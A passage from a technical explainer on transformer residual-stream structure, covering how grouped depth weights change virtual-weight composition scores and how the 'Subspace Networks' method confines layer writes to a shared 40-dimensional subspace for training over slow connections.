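A single routing factor can no longer describe the connection, so ordinary composition scores can be wrong even for a single pair of parts. For example, the directions $w = (1,0,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ and $r = (1,0,1,0)/\sqrt2$ are perpendicular, so their ordinary virtual weight is zero. But if the first two coordinates have a depth weight of 0.6 and the last two have a depth weight of 0.1, the actual virtual weight is $0.30 - 0.05 = 0.25$.

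The groups also limit how we can rotate the stream without changing the model's outputs. We can still rotate the coordinates within a group, but mixing coordinates from different groups generally changes the outputs. The group a signal occupies is therefore meaningful, unlike a coordinate number in an ordinary transformer.

### Forcing every layer to write in the same small subspace

Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, keep the single stream but restrict where layers can write. They want to train a model across computers with slow internet connections, where sending the stream from one layer to the next takes most of the time. In their main experiments, the stream has 4,096 dimensions, but all layers except the last must write within a shared 40-dimensional subspace, which training adjusts slowly.

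Word embeddings need more dimensions than the subspace provides, so each has a fixed part that uses the full width and a trainable part in the subspace. Every computer stores the fixed parts and can look up the right one from the token, so it needs to receive only 40 numbers per token to reconstruct the stream exactly, about a hundredth of the usual amount.

This did not visibly worsen performance in the main comparison. A model with 640 million parameters, trained on 12 billion tokens, reached a perplexity of 12.53 on web text and 12.67 on books, compared with 12.61 and 12.79 for an unrestricted model. It processed 22,000 tokens per second over slow connections, nearly as many as the unrestricted model in a data centre (22,500). Without compression, the speed over slow connections was only 871 tokens per second.

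A shared subspace improves the chance that layers can read one another's signals, but it also crowds those signals together. With 50 unrelated signals of length 1, the typical noise for a reader in the 40-dimensional subspace is $\sqrt{50/40} = 1.1$, compared with 0.11 if the signals could use all 4,096 dimensions. The perplexity results suggest that training can organise the signals much better than in this random estimate, or that these models need fewer of them at once.

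The encoding problem remains because the typed word "Peru" has a large fixed part outside the subspace, where no restricted layer can write. An inferred "Peru" therefore can't have the same vector as the typed one. A currency lookup can respond to both only if it relies on the part of the typed word's vector that lies in the 40 shared dimensions. Swapping typed and inferred entities within those dimensions would show whether it does, but measuring perplexity on ordinary text doesn't.
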